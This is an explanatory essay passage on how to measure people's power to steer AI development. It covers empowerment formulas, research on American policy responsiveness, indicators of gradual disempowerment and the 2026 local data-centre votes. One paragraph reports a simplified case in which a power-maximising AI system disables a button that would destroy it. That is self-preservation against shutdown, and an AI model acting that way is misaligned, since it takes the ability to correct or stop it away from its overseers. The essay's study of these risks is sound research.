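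Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this measure has no clear connection with attaining goals. They designed an alternative for AI systems to increase, but its formulas could also be used to measure how much power people have. It starts with a person's capability *C* for each goal she might have, which is roughly her probability of attaining that goal, reduced for every step she has to wait. If each step reduces it by 10 percent, her capability for a goal she is certain to reach in two steps is 0.81. The calculation requires a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes, but not knowledge of what she really wants.

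Her individual power *I*, in bits, combines her capabilities for all these goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

The parameter ζ gives extra weight to goals a person can reach reliably. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, her capability for each result is 0.5, and she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases.

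The model allows for mistakes in choosing, so more options do not always mean more power. For example, someone might pick the option she wants 87 percent of the time from a menu of 4, 53 percent from a menu of 19 and 17 percent from a menu of 100. Her power would be 1.6 bits with 4 options, 2.4 with 19 and 1.5 with 100. Klyubin's measure of empowerment would keep rising, reaching 6.6 bits with 100 options.

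Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's individual power into an aggregate *P*:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The parameter ξ, which can be any positive number, determines how much the formula favours equality. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 4 bits in total. If each has 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so *P* is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the sum is 1/16 + 1, so *P* is about −0.09.

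The choice of ξ can decide whether a change counts as a loss. Suppose two people start with 2 bits each, then one falls to 1 bit and the other rises to 6. With ξ at 1, *P* falls from 1 to 0.96, but with ξ at 0.1, it rises from −0.80 to −0.67. A higher ξ gives more weight to losses by the weakest. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain by *k* other people who had 1 bit each can make up for it when *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one person with ξ at 1 and 1,023 people with ξ at 10.

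The measure therefore depends on a view about whose steering counts. Adding an all-powerful person does not change *P*, so the hundred rulers in the earlier example would hardly affect it, and everyone else's powerlessness would determine the score. Anyone who thinks it is enough for some humans to steer would have to reject the formula. *P* also falls by 1 whenever the population doubles, even if each person's power stays the same, so a growing country would seem to be losing power unless researchers corrected for its size.

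### Joint power

Heitzig and Potham require *P* to depend only on the power of individuals. This seriously limits its use for measuring steering capacity, which is a joint ability, because people can have many private options while nobody can change the course they share.

An invented town of 1,001 residents shows how much the two can differ. Each resident chooses freely among 8 private options, such as where to work, and a majority vote decides whether an AI system keeps running the town. A goal combines a private option with a vote result, so there are 16 possible goals. The definition averages over everything the other residents might want, so each is equally likely to vote either way. A resident can be sure of getting her private option, but she has only about a 51 percent chance of getting the vote result she wants. Her power is log₂ (16 × 0.51²), or about 2.1 bits.

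Then the town abolishes the vote and keeps the AI system permanently. The 8 goals that include keeping it become certain and the other 8 impossible, so each resident now has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With ξ at 1, the town's aggregate rises from −7.9 to −7.0. Measured power rises because everyone else's votes are an unpredictable influence on a single voter's life, and abolishing the vote removed that influence. If researchers counted only private goals, each resident would have 3 bits both before and after the vote was abolished.

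As a group, however, the residents have lost their 1 bit of joint power. When they could vote, they could keep or dismiss the system if they agreed, and now they can't. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define every group's collective power this way and base the aggregate on it. This would measure steering better, but 30 people form more than a billion possible groups, so researchers would have to choose a few that matter, such as majorities and permanent minorities. They would also need to model whether a group whose members wanted the same thing would manage to act together, which is often uncertain.

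Another difficulty is that the measure counts power a person has only because an AI system helps her. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simplified cases, a system that maximises human power usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. They suggest reducing such dependence by making the system assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even against human power. A measure of steering capacity would need a similar correction, as in Oberman's index, which subtracts any part of a person's guarantee that she has lost.

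Nobody has calculated these quantities for a real society. Heitzig and Potham work with small invented situations and plan a method for larger ones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap, *G*, between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but note that neither side has an agreed scale. A widening gap would not by itself prove that control was inadequate, since safeguards might still have a wide margin, while a constant gap might already be dangerous.

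### Whether American policy follows average citizens

Political scientists have tried to apply a version of the basic test to existing governments. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government made each change. They compared the preferences of people on middle incomes with those of richer people and organised interest groups.

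Average citizens often got what they wanted. But once Gilens and Page took richer Americans and business groups into account, average citizens' preferences had a "minuscule, near-zero, statistically non-significant impact" on policy, as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*. Those two groups kept a substantial influence of their own. If that is right, a change in average citizens' preferences alone would have barely changed policy.

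Bashir (2015) argued that the method tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Equality by Lot's *Commentary on Gilens and Page, “Average citizens have no political influence”* (2014) questions whether as many as 1,779 of 1,932 cases could show a clear relationship between what the public wanted and what the government did, on the grounds that most laws are messy compromises. The statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

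The most important objection here is that middle-income and richer Americans usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported in 2017 that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the richer group got its way 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. Gilens and Page reply that people who win because the powerful happen to agree with them have only "democracy by coincidence". They are right that this is not influence, as the example of the two countries shows. But when two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is very hard to tell which one the government is following.

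Later studies are less bleak. Caughey and Warshaw found in *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) that policy in the American states follows public opinion, though it can take decades. Persson and Sundell compared opinion and policy in thirty European countries and found that the rich have only slightly more influence. The starting point is probably that average citizens have some influence, that it works slowly, and that the rich have more.

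Measuring how much influence citizens have lost to AI requires knowing how much they had before, and that starting level also affects how soon anyone could detect the loss. Suppose the government adopts about 30 percent of proposals, and strong public support raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 2,600 proposals to have a good chance of distinguishing this effect from none. At the rate at which Gilens and Page collected proposals, that would take more than thirty years. If public support raised the chance by 30 points, about 75 proposals would be enough, and collecting them would take less than a year. So if citizens' influence on policy is already weak, a study of this kind would probably detect its disappearance too late for anyone to act on it.

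### Indicators of AI use and of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment through indicators for the economy, culture and the state. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Most of the indicators track how much work AI does, which is weak evidence about steering without further information.

| Indicator | What it tracks | What would connect it with steering |
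|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | AI use | Who owns the AI systems, and whether voters can tax or redirect them |
| AI's share of major company decisions | Delegation | How often a board tries to reverse a decision and succeeds |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Delegation without checks | How much of the money a person could stop or recover |
| Complexity of legislation | How hard the law is to follow | Whether legislators can predict what a bill will do |
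| AI's role in the police and army | Fewer people who could refuse an order | How many people would have to refuse to stop an unlawful order |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Steering itself | Evidence that results change when voters' wishes change |

AI's share of GDP can be a misleading measure of lost steering. AI systems could produce 60 percent of a country's output while its citizens decided what happened to the profits, through pension funds and a working legislature. In another country, AI might produce only 10 percent of output but run the ministries, with nobody able to replace it.

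The complexity of legislation is an odd indicator of AI's influence, because laws were already very hard to understand before AI. The United States tax code, for example, had reached about four million words by 2012. AI systems could make the law more complicated, but they could also explain it to people who have never been able to understand it.

The share of decisions made by AI depends heavily on how researchers count them. A manager who signs whatever an AI system recommends would count as a human decision-maker. Sharma and colleagues warn that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work fitted human values less well, and a count of who made each decision would miss that loss.

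Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. Because these older figures have a long history, a steep fall in either would be easy to see. But it would show only that the economy needed people less. Treating it as proof that people had lost their influence would assume that the gradual disempowerment argument is correct.

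*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how to tell helpful use of AI from a loss of human influence. One way would be to measure how long institutions take to respond to people. Suppose tax offices take an average of six months to put a minister's new policy into practice, and some of them then adopt AI. If those offices come to take ten months while the rest still take six, AI has probably made them harder to steer. A drop to two months would suggest the opposite. The comparison works best if offices adopt AI at different times for reasons unrelated to how responsive they already are.

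*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also recommends tracking such measurements over time, once researchers have a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. It warns that control may decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. That is a good reason to start recording response times now, while many institutions without AI still exist for comparison.

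### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters tried to change the course of AI development where they live. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centre construction in 10 states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters favoured some restriction in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them altogether. One community in Wisconsin will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

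The votes are good evidence that people can notice a development, object to it together and change local rules. It's much harder to say whether the votes changed what the industry will build. Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that the voters decided only "not here". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned soon after the vote that investment would go to other communities.

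Whether moving a data centre counts as a failure of steering depends first on what voters wanted. Many were worried about water, noise and the local electricity grid. If a town wanted no data centre nearby and the developer built it 300 miles away, the town got what it wanted. The move is a failure only for people who wanted less construction overall, or slower AI development. Trapnell reports an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which is some evidence of a wider aim.

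A local refusal can fail to stop a project, as happened in Boulder City, Nevada. In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against moving forward with a data centre on city land. On 26 June the Las Vegas office of the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that manages much of the land in the western states, approved the project on an adjacent federal parcel, according to a letter from the Nevada congresswoman Dina Titus. The developer had withdrawn its application to the city by 7 July. The bureau's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, which covers an 88.5-acre site, cites an executive order on faster permits for data centres. The city council said the agency had not consulted it, News From The States reported, and the approval in effect removed the city's authority over the project.

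In November the city's voters also refused to allow data centres in a 107,400-acre area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. That vote could not have stopped the project, which lies outside the area, as Boulder City Review's *Proposed data center draws ire of some Boulder City residents* had explained. Someone who counted only election results would record a win for residents, even though the data centre they had objected to could still be built nearby.

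The city decided to appeal to an Interior Department board and ask for a halt to construction, according to Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*. KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reported on 2 December that the project faced legal and environmental scrutiny after the appeals board's ruling. A delay or new conditions would be a partial success for the residents.

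Researchers cannot settle the national question by comparing towns that voted for restrictions with towns that did not, because only one town voted the other way and the towns affect one another. Suppose developers planned 10 projects in towns that then voted for bans and 10 in similar towns without a vote. A year later, they are building 2 in the first group and 18 in the second. The total is still 20, even though the towns with bans have 16 fewer projects than the others. If the second group had 14, the total would be 16, and only that fall of 4 would be a change of course.

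The same calculation applies to states. Kump cites an estimate by Cleanview, a market research firm, that about 40 percent of planned American data centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. If they kept their promises and all the refused projects moved elsewhere, planned national capacity would not fall. If three quarters moved, it would fall by 10 percent. These governors could affect capacity far more than the 41 local measures, partly because it is harder for developers to avoid a state than a town.

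The number of projects that move depends on how many places cannot refuse them. West Virginia's 2025 law exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, including zoning. By contrast, Richland Parish in Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty, accepted a Meta campus costing more than 50 billion dollars, and Kump treats this as the community's own choice. Both places may end up with data centres, but they differ on the basic test. If people in Richland Parish had wanted something else, they could probably have resisted, while a West Virginia town's objections to a certified project would have little legal effect.

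A fall in construction would not prove that voters caused it. Hansen (2026), in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*, suggests that Wall Street's cooler attitude to the industry and the election of politicians sceptical of data centres could both slow building in Georgia. To separate the two causes, researchers could look at countries where the same companies build with money from the same investors but voters imposed no new limits. If construction slowed equally there, the votes would probably not be the main cause.

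Some of the measures also followed earlier restrictions. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before election day, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. A ban also changes little in a town where nobody planned to build. The useful projects to follow are those that developers had already proposed in places that then restricted them.

| What happens to those projects | What it would suggest |
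|---|---|
| Developers build them elsewhere at the same size, speed and cost | The votes moved the buildings |
| Developers build them elsewhere, but later or at greater cost | The votes slowed construction somewhat |
| Developers build them on terms that meet residents' complaints | The votes changed how companies build, not how much |
| Developers cancel them, and building elsewhere does not make up the difference | The votes reduced construction, if money and power supplies had not already done so |

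*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026) reports that the industry said after the vote that it would work to earn local trust. Such statements are weak evidence that voters can still influence the industry. Contracts are better evidence, for example if developers agree to pay for grid upgrades or stop asking local officials to sign secrecy agreements.

Another useful measure would be whether local objections lead to rules for larger areas. A group in Ohio wants a statewide vote next year on a constitutional amendment about data centres, but *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that record turnout in November made this harder. Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so higher turnout in that election raises the number of signatures a campaign needs before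 the next.

A month after the vote, none of the outcomes in the table can be ruled out. Finding out which one happened will take several years and require a list of what developers had planned before 3 November, including projects they have since withdrawn. Somebody has to compile that list soon, because companies have little reason to keep a public record of buildings they decided to put elsewhere.
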